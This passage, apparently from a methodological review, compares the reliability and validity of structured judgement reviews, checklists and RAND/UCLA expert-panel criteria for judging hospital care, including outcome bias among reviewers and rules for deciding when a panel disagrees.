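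Hutchinson and colleagues wanted a looser form that would also capture reviewers' reasons, so they had reviewers write comments to go with their scores for the three phases of care and for care overall. This became England's Structured Judgement Review. The National Mortality Case Record Review Programme's *Using the structured judgement review method* (2016) explains the method to people who review hospital deaths. NHS staff still learn it, for example from Everatt's *208 Structured Judgement Review* (2025), a course at a trust in the north of England.

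Reviewers' written comments generally matched their scores. In their later study of 20 hospitals, Hutchinson and colleagues counted favourable and critical comments on the patients who died. The five patients with the lowest overall score had 13 favourable comments and 48 critical ones, while the 24 with the highest score had 127 favourable and 6 critical. A few scores seemed not to fit the comments. One patient got a 3 overall although the reviewer thought that staff had been slow to respond to his failing breathing, and the researchers suggested that a 2 would have fitted better. Only one physician reviewed each patient, so the match shows only that reviewers' scores were consistent with their own comments. A second reviewer might have written different comments and given a different score.

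Estimates of the method's reliability differ widely. Doctors in the 2010 study reached an ICC of 0.52, whereas Bion and colleagues, who also called their method structured judgement review, found the kappa of 0.105 described earlier. Differences between the studies could explain the gap. The 2010 study covered only COPD and heart failure, and the doctors who read the same notes worked in the same hospital. Bion and colleagues included emergency medical admissions of every kind and paired reviewers at random. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, the plan for their study, specified that reviewers would classify errors and give one overall grade, without a score for each phase. Neither study tested the method on deaths alone, its main use in the NHS.

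Two reviewers can apply very different standards even when they use the same form. Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues developed a seven-point form for children's emergency care in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*. One reviewer rated the plan for discharge and follow-up "extremely appropriate" for 10 children (5.6 per cent), and the other did so for 64 (36.0 per cent), so they disagreed about this rating for at least 54 children, or about 30 per cent.

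The cardiologists who used RAND's form had kappas of 0.2 to 0.6. These results range from below to above Goldman's average of 0.31 for physicians' ratings in general. Neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Bion and colleagues had anyone review the same notes without a form, so we can't tell from their figures how much the structure adds.

### A direct comparison in nine hospitals

The evidence on checklists is better because Hutchinson and colleagues had the same people review the same notes with both a structured form and a checklist. The reviewers were 16 doctors in specialist training, 13 nurses and other clinical staff, and 9 audit staff with no clinical training. They worked in nine randomly selected English hospitals and read 684 sets of notes from patients whose COPD or heart failure had suddenly worsened. Each reviewer first filled in the structured form, then reviewed the notes again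 with a checklist of 37 items for COPD or 33 for heart failure. The checklist score was the percentage of items met.

All the reviewers had a day of training, which used stroke cases to avoid influencing their views on the two illnesses in the study. They also received the national guidelines. Otherwise, the researchers deliberately let the reviewers use their own standards.

The table gives the ICC between reviewers of the same type, with 95 per cent confidence intervals for the published averages. The last two columns show averages of the same results weighted by the number of records each pair or trio of reviewers read.

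| | Form, published | Checklist, published | Form, by records | Checklist, by records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.52 (0.41 to 0.62) | 0.88 (0.83 to 0.93) | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Nurses and other clinical staff | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.59) | 0.74 (0.66 to 0.82) | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Audit staff | 0.47 (0.22 to 0.66) | 0.61 (0.47 to 0.76) | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The doctors' 0.88 depends heavily on two doctors who reached 0.96 on only 14 records. The other three groups of doctors had ICCs of 0.64 or 0.65. The published average gives more weight to results with a small estimated error, and an ICC close to 1 appears very precise even when it comes from a few records. The 0.68 is probably a better guide to what a checklist achieves. The same problem affects the form, where three doctors at one hospital reached 0.67 while the other groups had 0.33, −0.03 and −0.44.

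With either average, doctors need far fewer reviews to reach the same reliability when they use the checklist instead of the form. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take four reviews with the form or one with the checklist using the published averages, and eight with the form or two with the checklist using the averages weighted by records.

Agreement rose substantially in five of the nine groups of reviewers that had results for both tools, barely changed in one (from 0.22 to 0.27) and fell in three. The three groups where it fell had agreed best when using the form. This may mean that a checklist helps most when reviewers' standards differ, but chance could produce the same pattern. Groups with unusually low agreement the first time would tend to do better the second time anyway, especially with so few records.

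Two features of the study affect the size of the gap in opposite directions. The researchers converted the form's scores, but not the checklist's, to ranks before calculating the ICC. This gave the form an advantage by removing differences in severity from its scores. When they instead sorted the form's scores into three grades and calculated kappa, it was 0.51 for the doctors, 0.30 for the audit staff and 0.22 for the nurses. However, every reviewer used the checklist second, when they already knew the notes, which may have helped them find the same facts.

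Missing data were not a serious problem with either tool. Reviewers left an average of about 1.5 checklist items blank per review, with little difference between the three types of staff. On the form, they usually filled in well over 90 per cent of the scores, but audit staff left out the overall score in 16 per cent of their COPD reviews, perhaps because they found it easier to score a phase than to sum up a patient's whole treatment.

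The study also reports "intra-rater consistency" of 0.71 to 0.81 for the form. This is the correlation between a reviewer's average score for the three phases and the same reviewer's overall score. Nobody read the notes a second time with the form, so the correlation does not show whether reviewers would have repeated their scores.

The two tools gave similar average scores, between 71 and 79 per cent for every type of staff. For doctors and audit staff, the researchers took the lack of a significant difference as a sign that the tools agreed reasonably well. This is weak evidence, because two tools can give the same average even if the patients who score well on one score badly on the other.

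### Why checklists raise agreement

The main reason is probably that a checklist leaves less room for personal standards. When different types of staff used the form to review the same notes, the ICC for overall care was 0.43 between doctors and nurses and 0.24 between doctors and audit staff. Doctors and audit staff agreed no better than chance on the admission phase (−0.01), and their ICC for initial management was 0.03.

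The reviewers' comments suggest why. Doctors wrote mostly about technical care and often said whether it was good. Nurses paid more attention to care plans, observations and preparations for discharge, and audit staff often just listed facts from the notes. With the pneumonia patient, a doctor might concentrate on the late antibiotic and a nurse on whether anyone had explained the tablets to him before he went home. Both could be right about the part they noticed and still give different overall scores. A checklist directs everyone to the same facts, and someone with no clinical training can tell that an antibiotic given at five o'clock came more than four hours after noon.

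A second possible reason is that each judgement covers less. If that alone raised agreement, reviewers should also have agreed more about single phases of care than about care overall. Doctors did agree more about initial management than about care overall (0.70 against 0.52), but nurses (0.22 against 0.46) and audit staff (0.10 against 0.47) agreed less. Dividing a review into parts evidently does not help much if reviewers still apply their own standards to each part.

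Small judgements can help in another way, because a reviewer's slips on different items partly cancel out in the total. Suppose a checklist has 33 items and the answers to each have a reliability of 0.50, so that reviewers' slips and real differences between patients contribute equally to the variance. If meeting one item is unrelated to meeting the others, the total also has a reliability of 0.50. But patients who receive one part of their care are often more likely to receive the rest. If the correlation between items is only 0.10, the variance from real differences becomes 1 + 32 × 0.10 = 4.2 times the variance from slips, and the reliability of the total is 4.2 / 5.2, or 0.81.

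Adding up the items cancels out a reviewer's mistakes only if the mistakes are unrelated. A reviewer who marks an item as failed whenever the notes are unclear will repeat the same kind of mistake, and it will remain in the total.

Checklists also have a shared unit of scoring, since each item met adds the same amount for every reviewer. On a form, two reviewers with the same opinion may still choose different numbers. Hutchinson and colleagues ranked the form's scores because they expected reviewers to use the scale differently, and they saw no need to rank the checklist's scores.

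### Items that still need judgement

Suppose the hospital adds two items to its pneumonia checklist, "timely switch from drip to tablets" and "follow-up X-ray arranged". The man switched to tablets on the third day, which the geriatrician considers timely and the specialist considers a day late. The notes do not mention a follow-up X-ray, so the specialist marks that item as not met, but the geriatrician marks it as met because she knows the chest clinic usually books one. The geriatrician's total is now 71 per cent and the specialist's is 43 per cent.

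*Intra- and inter-rater reliability of an electronic health record audit* (Injeyan, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2021) compared factual items with items that needed judgement. Three chiropractors used a 61-item checklist to audit the same 24 patient files from a Canadian teaching clinic. They answered yes or no to the 20 items that the researchers considered objective, and rated the 41 subjective ones "complete", "partially complete" or "absent". They could also mark any item as not applicable. Each chiropractor audited eight of the files again about three weeks later.

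| | Objective items | Subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between auditors | 82% | 70% |
| Kappa between auditors | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Agreement with own earlier answers | 89% | 82% |
| Kappa with own earlier answers | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The need for judgement may not explain the whole difference, because the subjective items also had more possible answers and so more ways to disagree. Agreement on single items varied widely, although these results are imprecise with so few files. Kappa was 0.94 for whether the patient's consent to a physical examination was on file, and −0.21 for whether the account of the main complaint was complete. One item classed as objective had a kappa of only 0.05. It required a yes or no answer, but reviewers still had to judge whether the goals in the file were "appropriate" and "specific".

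On some items, the three auditors were each consistent but disagreed with one another. When they repeated their own reviews, they gave the same answer 88 per cent of the time on whether a form for exchanging medical information was present and complete, but different auditors agreed on it only 35 per cent of the time. The results were similar for whether a planned re-evaluation had taken place on schedule. The auditors were probably following different private rules, perhaps about what counted as complete or where in the electronic record to look. Settled differences of this kind can also make up part of the residual in ratings of overall care, and a checklist removes them only if its instructions cover the point on which reviewers differ.

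Auditors can disagree even when an item sets a precise time limit. When asked whether a case had been signed off in less than seven days, they agreed with each other only 31 per cent of the time and with their own earlier answers only half the time. They had to answer "complete", "partially complete" or "absent", options poorly suited to a question about a number of days. Injeyan and colleagues recommended clearer items, more training and a guidebook for auditors.

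Plain facts can also be hard to establish from patient charts. In *Quality of care assessment in geriatric evaluation and management units*, nurses extracted information from the charts of older patients. On most items, a nurse who reviewed the same chart twice gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time. But on the item about identifying a family physician, different nurses agreed on only 64 per cent of charts, with a kappa of 0.19.

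Reviewers in the English weekend study had to record whether a specialist had seen each patient within 14 hours of admission. In about 140 of the 4,000 cases, Bion and colleagues counted such a visit as only "probable" because the notes did not document it clearly. A stricter reviewer could reasonably have answered no in those cases.

When writing their checklists, Hutchinson and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by dropping criteria that the notes were unlikely to cover. This makes agreement easier, but it also leaves out any care that staff seldom write down. The reviewers also rated the quality of the notes fairly highly, at 4.3 out of 6 for COPD and 4.7 for heart failure. Agreement may be lower in hospitals that keep worse records or use less carefully chosen items.

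## Why higher agreement can leave accuracy unchanged

The lung specialist and the geriatrician both scored the pneumonia patient's care at 60 per cent on the five-item checklist, but that score may still be a poor measure of how good the care was. If a checklist leaves out much of what makes care good, everyone who uses it will miss the same things. Reviewers can also share a bias, such as judging a decision more harshly once they know that the patient died.

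### Reliability and the correlation with quality

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman showed that random error in two measurements weakens the correlation between them. Applied to reviews of care, his result is:

observed correlation with true quality = (correlation of the error-free score with quality) × √reliability

The error-free score is the average a case would get if an unlimited number of reviewers scored it by the same method. It does not depend on which reviewers read the notes, but it may still leave out part of what matters.

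The square root arises because researchers measure reliability as the correlation between two reviewers' scores. *Classical Test Theory and the Measurement of Reliability*, a textbook chapter, treats each score as the error-free score plus a random error, so two reviewers' scores for the same case are related only through the error-free score. If each reviewer's scores have a correlation of r with the error-free scores, their correlation with each other is r × r. One reviewer's correlation with the error-free score is therefore the square root of the reliability.

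Suppose a checklist has a reliability of 0.8 but covers so little of good care that its score, free of random error, would correlate only 0.5 with quality. Free judgement has a reliability of only 0.25, but its error-free score would correlate 0.9 with quality. A single review is about equally accurate with either method, because 0.5 × √0.8 and 0.9 × √0.25 are both about 0.45. Averaging several independent reviews makes free judgement more accurate than the checklist, because averaging reduces random error but can't raise the checklist's correlation with quality above 0.5.

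| Reviews averaged | Checklist: correlation with quality | Free judgement: correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 12 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Four reviews raise the reliability of free judgement to 0.57 and that of the checklist to 0.94, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. The checklist already had little random error, so extra reviewers hardly help. A hospital choosing by reliability alone would pick the checklist.

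The result depends on the invented figures of 0.5 and 0.9. If both error-free scores had the same correlation with quality, the checklist would be more accurate with any number of reviewers. The calculation relies on the assumptions of the Spearman–Brown formula and also assumes that reviewers' errors are unrelated to the quality of the care.

Some errors do not average out. The textbook gives the example of sorting young chicks by sex. The only possible mistake about a male chick is to call it female, so the average of repeated attempts is still slightly off. Similarly, a bias that all reviewers share stays in the "error-free" score, which is free only of random error.

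### Checklists compared with experts and outcomes

Nobody can observe the quality of care directly, so researchers test checklists against expert opinion, other methods of review or what happened to the patients. In *Physician Preference for Criteria Mapping in Medical Care Evaluation* (1978), Greenfield, Kaplan and colleagues first scored the same 66 charts, all for women with signs of a urinary infection, against three sets of criteria. One was a 40-item list from the American Society of Internal Medicine, and another was a seven-item list by the clinic's staff. The third was a branching "criteria map" with 97 items. Only about five applied to any one patient, depending on factors such as whether she was pregnant or diabetic.

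Care counted as inadequate if it met fewer than 60 per cent of the criteria. By that rule, care was inadequate in all 66 cases under the long list, 27 under the short list and 15 under the map. The short list and the map gave the same verdict on 43 charts, a kappa of about 0.23. These two written standards for one common illness agreed no better than two physicians often do without written standards. Changing the pass mark would not have reconciled the two methods, because their scores did not rank the cases in a similar order.

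Ten physicians then read summaries of the 23 disputed cases and chose between the two verdicts without knowing which method had produced each. At least seven made the same choice in 12 cases, and in 11 of those they chose the map's verdict. In one disputed case, a woman had received a suitable drug for ten days. Her care failed under the short list partly because nobody had repeated the urine test. It passed under the map because her culture counted as negative and she had no history of infection, so she did not need another test. Eight of the 11 cases where the physicians preferred the map's verdict involved complications or unusual symptoms that a fixed list could not allow for.

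This is fairly good evidence that using a short list can lead to wrong judgements about complicated patients, but Greenfield and colleagues had developed criteria mapping themselves, and the ten physicians worked at the university where the map originated. Nobody asked the physicians about the 43 charts on which the two methods agreed, though both methods could have been wrong about those.

The method of review made an even larger difference in the study by Brook and Appel (1973), the source of the earlier figures of 2 and 63 per cent for adequate care. *Quality of Health Care* distinguishes three implicit methods, based on reviewers' own standards, and two explicit methods, based on written criteria. It describes explicit review of process as the strictest and implicit review of outcomes as the most lenient. But two methods can have very different pass marks and still rank cases in the same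 order. *Quality of Health Care* also cites a study in which explicit review, implicit review and adjusted death rates all ranked teaching hospitals first, other urban hospitals second and rural hospitals last. These rankings use averages over many patients, so they do not show that the methods agree about individual patients.

The most favourable evidence for checklists comes from Ashton, Kuykendall and colleagues (1999), in *An empirical assessment of the validity of explicit and implicit process-of-care criteria*. They applied three methods of assessing care to the records of about 2,500 patients with heart failure, diabetes or lung disease in 12 US veterans' hospitals. Two methods used explicit criteria, one weighting them equally and the other unequally, and the third was structured implicit review. All three sets of scores were highly correlated, so the choice of weights apparently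 mattered little.

Ashton and colleagues also checked whether patients who returned to hospital unexpectedly within 14 days had received worse care during their first stay. On the explicit criteria, readmitted patients with heart failure or diabetes scored significantly lower for readiness to go home, and those with lung disease scored lower for the tests and examinations done on admission. Implicit scores were also lower for readmitted patients, but the difference was significant only for diabetes. The researchers concluded that all the methods measured the same thing, and they preferred explicit criteria because reviewers agreed more when they used them.

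Spearman's formula predicts this pattern. If two methods measure the same thing, the less reliable one will correlate more weakly with readmission. On this evidence, the gap between 0.5 and 0.9 in the example may favour free judgement too much. However, readmission reflects only part of the quality of care, and methods that correlate highly with each other may still miss the same things.

Low reliability can also make a valid checklist look useless. *Process and outcome lack of correlation*, a 1978 audit of patients with high blood pressure in a family practice, found no association between process scores and blood pressure control. But its two auditors agreed completely on only 29 per cent of charts. The criteria may have had little to do with good treatment, or the auditors' errors may have hidden a real connection.

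Expert judgement can also be an unreliable standard. In *Appropriateness of Care*, a RAND study, eight physicians rated how appropriate endarterectomy, an operation to clear a narrowed artery, would be in 45 clinical situations. They also estimated the chance of outcomes such as a stroke with and without the operation, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate how appropriate it was. The correlation between a physician's ratings and the results calculated from their own estimates ranged from −0.38 to 0.45, and was significantly positive for only two of the eight. Either the physicians' ratings or their estimates must have been unreliable guides to what would benefit patients, so a checklist that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong.

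### The case for checklists

A checklist also lets a doctor who gets a low score see which items were missing and dispute them, which is hard with only an overall grade. Nurses or trained technicians can do the scoring, so each review takes less of a physician's time. *Quality of Health Care* recommends using only process criteria that have sound scientific support or the formal agreement of experts. A checklist item based on a good trial may be right even when most physicians would judge the case differently.

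Writing and updating such criteria is expensive, which encourages people to measure whatever is easy to count. In the mid-1990s, the most widely used American system for comparing health plans relied mostly on administrative data. Five of its nine quality indicators concerned prevention, and nobody knew whether plans that did well on them were also good at treating serious illness. *Quality of Health Care* gives reasons to doubt that they were. Prenatal clinics that were good at screening were not consistently good at following up abnormal results, and the ranking of six teaching hospitals changed depending on which treatment was reviewed.

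### Judging a decision by its result

A broad set of criteria does not prevent a bias that all the reviewers share. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether anaesthetists judged the same care differently when it led to a worse injury. They took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They divided the versions at random into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study.

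The anaesthetists rated the care by their own standards as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it was changed from permanent to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Hugh and Dekker (2009) report in *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* that reviewers were also more willing to judge the care at all when the injury was severe.

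Psychologists call this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias, which makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened, but the two often occur together. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) found both in an experiment with 191 Dutch doctors, reported in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. Each doctor read four short cases and was randomly assigned to learn that the result was good, that it was bad, or nothing about it. The table shows how many rated the care adequate in three of the cases.

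| | Good result | No result given | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the fourth case, where a patient with a headache received excellent care, the result made no significant difference. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew of the bad result also put its likelihood at 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent among those who did not know the result.

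The bias seems to be widespread among reviewers. *The presence of outcome bias in emergency physician retrospective judgments* (2011), a similar experiment with 587 emergency physicians, found no evidence that some were especially prone to it. For care of middling quality, the patient's outcome moved ratings by about one grade, for example from average to good. Good outcomes raised ratings more than bad outcomes lowered them, so poor care that happens to end well may be especially likely to escape criticism.

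### How a shared bias can raise agreement

A hospital could send two reviewers 100 copies of the abdominal pain case, half with the good result and half with the bad one. The care would be identical in every copy, so there would be no differences in quality to detect. If the reviewers responded like the doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study, they would agree on 65 per cent of the copies, with a kappa of 0.22. That kappa is close to the reliability of a single review of whether a death was preventable, but here it would come entirely from the bias caused by knowing the result. With the result hidden, the reviewers would agree on 73 per cent of the copies, but kappa would be zero.

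Real cases also differ in quality. In the earlier example, the cases accounted for 25 of the 100 points of variance in ratings, and the reviewers and the residual accounted for the other 75. Suppose those 25 points reflect only true quality. Suppose also that half of the patients die for reasons unrelated to their care, and that every reviewer who knows a patient died lowers the rating for that case by 10 points. This adds 25 more points of variance, shared by all these reviewers.

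| | Result hidden | Result visible |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer: reliability | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| One reviewer: correlation with quality | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Twelve reviewers: reliability | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Twelve reviewers: correlation with quality | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The bias raises reliability and lowers accuracy, and the loss of accuracy is greater with 12 reviewers than with one. If all the patients had died, every rating would have dropped by the same 10 points and reliability would not have changed. In a programme that covers only deaths, all the reviewers could therefore be too harsh, and their level of agreement would not reveal it.

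Reviewers can share a bias and still disagree. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2016) asked 37 physicians to choose from a list the reasoning errors they saw in each case, such as settling on a diagnosis too early. The physicians found an average of 3.45 errors per case when the result implied a wrong diagnosis and 1.75 when it implied a correct one. But they agreed on which errors were present little more than chance would predict, with kappas for individual errors between 0.000 and 0.044.

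*Peer review of the quality of care* found higher agreement on outcomes than on process. This shows why a visible result could help reviewers agree, but it does not demonstrate bias, because the reviewers were supposed to rate outcomes. The study recommends emphasizing outcomes more to improve reliability, which is reasonable for finding out how patients are doing but would be a poor way to judge a decision.

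### Can a result be evidence about the decision?

When the notes are incomplete, it is sometimes reasonable for a reviewer to judge a decision more harshly because the patient died, since the death makes it more likely that the doctor missed something. A harsher verdict is harder to justify when the reviewer knows everything that the decision-maker knew. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, which repeated an experiment from 1988, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition who could expect to live five years longer after an operation that kills 8 per cent of patients. Participants learned either that the operation had succeeded or that it had failed. They already knew the risk, so a failure was not new evidence about whether it had been wise to operate.

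Evidence from real notes is less clear than evidence from short written cases. In the 20 English hospitals that Hutchinson and colleagues studied, reviewers did not give significantly lower scores to patients who died. Full notes may give reviewers more to consider besides the result. The patients who died may also have received better care, with bias cancelling out the difference. Only an experiment that varied the result could distinguish these explanations.

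Experience does not seem to protect reviewers from hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, describes a survey in which 93 British clinicians judged the care of patients who then recovered or died. They rated the same care of a swollen leg as good if the patient recovered and poor if the patient died the next day, and senior clinicians were as susceptible as junior ones.

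Asking reviewers to explain their grades may not help either. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025), 62 supervisors graded trainee doctors' reasoning. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered in one version and turned out to have a clot in the other. Across six such cases, the average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one, where 6 is a pass. The supervisors then wrote comments and scored the cases again, but their grades did not change significantly. About 97 per cent of the comments were about the reasoning rather than the result, so someone who read only the comments could easily have concluded that the result had not affected the grades.

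### Hiding the result

To hide the outcome from reviewers, someone has to cut off the notes at the moment of the decision. For the woman with COPD, the reviewer would see everything up to ten o'clock on Sunday night, including the blood result, and then judge the plan to repeat the test at six. The person who prepares the notes should follow a fixed rule, because choosing what to include could introduce another bias. But a strict cut-off could exclude relevant facts that were recorded late. If the doctor wrote at eleven that the woman had refused a mask an hour earlier, the reviewer would not see it.

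The reason for a review can also reveal the outcome. To hide it, a programme that reviews only deaths would have to include patients who survived. In a malpractice claim, the reviewer knows that someone has alleged an injury. Hugh and Dekker think that hiding the outcome from expert witnesses is inherently difficult and that the known ways of reducing the bias are relatively ineffective. A checklist of recorded facts should be less vulnerable to the bias, because knowing that a patient died does not change the recorded time of the first antibiotic.

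Reviewers who never see the outcome cannot judge whether the decision harmed the patient. They could instead give the decision a final grade before reading the rest of the notes to judge harm and preventability. A hospital that made this change might find that its reviewers' kappa fell, as in the abdominal pain example, even though their grades reflected the quality of the decisions more accurately.

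## Criteria set in advance by expert panels

The COPD checklist in the invented example had no item for a patient who was tiring and whose blood result fell just short of the threshold for mask ventilation. Before anyone reviews a case, a panel of experts can rate written descriptions of such patients to decide how doctors should treat them. The most widely studied method is the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, which researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s.

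The investigators wanted to know why surgeons in some parts of the United States operated much more often than surgeons elsewhere. One theory was that any rate above the lowest meant needless surgery. *Appropriateness criteria* (Shekelle, 2008) recounts that the investigators first hoped to identify needless operations from published studies alone. They examined the literature on six procedures and found that it did not settle the question for most kinds of patient, so they turned to experts to fill the gaps. Contrary to the theory, areas that did more procedures did not have a higher proportion of inappropriate ones, according to *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001).

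### How a panel sets its criteria

Researchers first summarise the evidence on a procedure, including weaker studies where no good trials exist, so that every panellist works from the same material. Meanwhile, clinicians write a list of scenarios, each describing a type of patient by symptoms, medical history and test results. No patient should fit two scenarios, and patients who fit the same one must be similar enough for one answer to suit them all. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

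A scenario for the woman who died on the Sunday night might describe a patient over 75 with severe COPD, whose carbon dioxide is rising after a day of drug treatment, whose blood is not quite acidic enough to meet the usual threshold, and who is awake but tiring.

The original panels had nine members, and later ones have had between 7 and 15, usually from several specialties. Each panellist works alone and rates how appropriate the procedure would be in every scenario. A 1 means that the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits, and a 9 means the reverse. A 5 means that they are about equal or that the panellist cannot judge. Panellists ignore cost and imagine an average patient, physician and hospital. With practice they rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour, or about one every 20 seconds, so they inevitably make some mistakes.

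The panel then meets for a day or two. Each panellist receives a sheet with their own ratings and the spread of everyone else's. A moderator, preferably a physician who does not specialise in the procedure, directs the discussion towards the scenarios whose ratings varied most. Afterwards, each panellist rates every scenario again individually.

Nobody presses the panelists to agree. The second round is meant to separate real clinical disagreement from differences caused by fatigue or misunderstanding. Suppose the lung specialist gives mask ventilation an 8 and the geriatrician gives it a 3. In the discussion, they learn that the specialist was picturing a patient close to exhaustion, while the geriatrician was picturing one who was merely sleepy at ten at night. The panel can then split the scenario in two, perhaps by breathing rate. If the two physicians now give similar ratings, their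 earlier difference came from picturing different patients. If they still give an 8 and a 3, they disagree about the treatment, and the panel's results record that disagreement.

The consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health, by contrast, kept their panels behind closed doors until they agreed on a statement. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, argue that this gives dominant members too much influence and often produces a statement of only what everyone can accept. Coulter works at RAND and is not neutral, but forcing a consensus would hide the disagreement that a study of reliability needs to measure.

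Even if the panel rates mask ventilation as appropriate, the doctor who waited was not necessarily wrong, because "appropriate" means only that the benefits exceed the harms by enough to make the procedure worth doing. To judge omissions, the panel rates in a further round whether the procedure is also necessary. A procedure is necessary only if failing to offer it would be improper care, it has a reasonable chance of helping, and the benefit is not small. The complaint about the woman's care is that the doctor did too little, so a reviewer would need the panel's rating of necessity.

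### When a panel counts as disagreeing

For each scenario, the panel's median rating classifies the procedure as inappropriate (1 to 3), uncertain (4 to 6) or appropriate (7 to 9). If the panel disagrees, the procedure is classified as uncertain whatever the median. Under what Fitch and colleagues call the classic rule, a nine-member panel disagrees when at least three members give a rating of 1 to 3 and at least three give a rating of 7 to 9. The minimum at each end is four for panels of 11 to 13, and five for panels of 14 to 16.

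Suppose nine panellists rate mask ventilation in the COPD scenario at 2, 3, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 8 and only two ratings are low, so ventilation is classed as appropriate. The panel even counts as in agreement, because no more than two ratings are outside the range that contains the median. If one of the panellists who gave a 7 had given a 1 instead, the median would still be 8, but the panel would be in disagreement, with three low ratings and six high ones, and ventilation would be classed as uncertain.

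RAND's researchers also expressed the rule statistically. If 90 per cent of all similar experts would rate a scenario at 4 or above, the chance that two or more of nine panellists would rate it lower is about 23 per cent. The chance of three or more doing so is about 5 per cent, so three or more low ratings suggest that experts as a whole are divided.

Researchers have also used other rules, and the verdict on the COPD scenario depends on which one they choose.

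| The panel disagrees if | Original ratings | One 7 changed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least three ratings are 1–3 and at least three are 7–9 (classic) | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| At least one rating is 1 and at least one is 9 | Appropriate | Uncertain |
| At least one rating is 1–3 and at least one is 7–9 | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The IPR exceeds the IPRAS | Appropriate | Appropriate |

The last rule came from a Spanish group that wanted a measure for panels of any size. The interpercentile range (IPR) is the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings. The panel disagrees if this distance exceeds a limit called the IPRAS, the interpercentile range adjusted for symmetry:

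IPRAS = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry index

The asymmetry index is the distance between 5, the middle of the scale, and the midpoint of the two percentiles. The rule allows a wider spread when the ratings centre nearer one end, because most panellists are then on the same side of the question. When the ratings centre on 5, even a moderate spread puts panellists on both sides. The group chose the constants 2.35 and 1.5 to reproduce the classic rule as closely as possible.

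For the changed ratings, the two percentiles are 4.6 and 8.0, so the IPR is 3.4. Their midpoint is 6.3, which is 1.3 from the middle of the scale, so the IPRAS is 2.35 + 1.5 × 1.3 = 4.30. The IPR is below the IPRAS, so the panel does not disagree and ventilation remains appropriate.

In a first test on 5,566 scenarios, the classic rule and the IPRAS gave different results in only 96. Fitch and colleagues prefer the IPRAS in such cases, and give the example of a 12-member panel with eight low ratings and four high ones. The classic rule classifies the procedure as uncertain, while the IPRAS classifies it as inappropriate. Which is better depends on whether a third of the experts should be able to block a verdict, which can't be determined from the formula.

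Many real scenarios are close to the boundary between two classes. In 1996, a Spanish panel rated about 2,000 scenarios for heart procedures, and about 90 of the results looked inconsistent. For example, a procedure might be rated appropriate for a patient with a normal stress test but not for a similar patient with an abnormal one. In most of the 90, a small change in one or two panellists' ratings would have changed the class. The panel met again and reclassified some of them, nearly always as more appropriate.

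### Whether a second panel would agree

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, set up three panels on coronary revascularisation (bypass surgery or angioplasty to restore blood flow to the heart) and three on hysterectomy. They drew the members at random from experts nominated by specialty societies, giving each nine-member panel a mix of specialties. The three panels for each procedure rated the same scenarios independently.

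| Question | Agreement among the three panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is revascularisation inappropriate? | 95%, 94% and 96% | 0.52 |
| Is revascularisation necessary? | 93%, 92% and 92% | 0.83 |
| Is hysterectomy inappropriate? | 88%, 70% and 74% | 0.51 |

The heart panels agreed on about 95 per cent of scenarios when identifying inappropriate use, but kappa was only 0.52. These figures imply that each panel rated the procedure inappropriate in only about 55 of every 1,000 scenarios. The two panels would agree that it was inappropriate in 30 of those, and disagree on 50 scenarios in total. Each panel would therefore have 25 scenarios on its "inappropriate" list, nearly half, that were missing from the other's.

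Shekelle and colleagues also applied each panel's criteria to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100 per cent between panels, which presumably means that the highest figure was twice the lowest. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20 per cent.

They concluded that the criteria may be useful for comparing populations but should not by themselves direct the care of individual patients. This distinction makes sense because a strict panel will tend to raise the rate at every hospital, so the hospitals may still be ranked correctly. But if a patient fits one of the disputed scenarios, the panel's strictness can change the judgement about that patient's care.

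Fitch and colleagues suggest that panels are more reliable when they have strong evidence to work from, as they did for the heart procedures. The kappas for inappropriate use are almost identical, so they do not show this. But inappropriate scenarios were much rarer for the heart procedures, which tends to lower kappa, so the heart panels may still have been more consistent.

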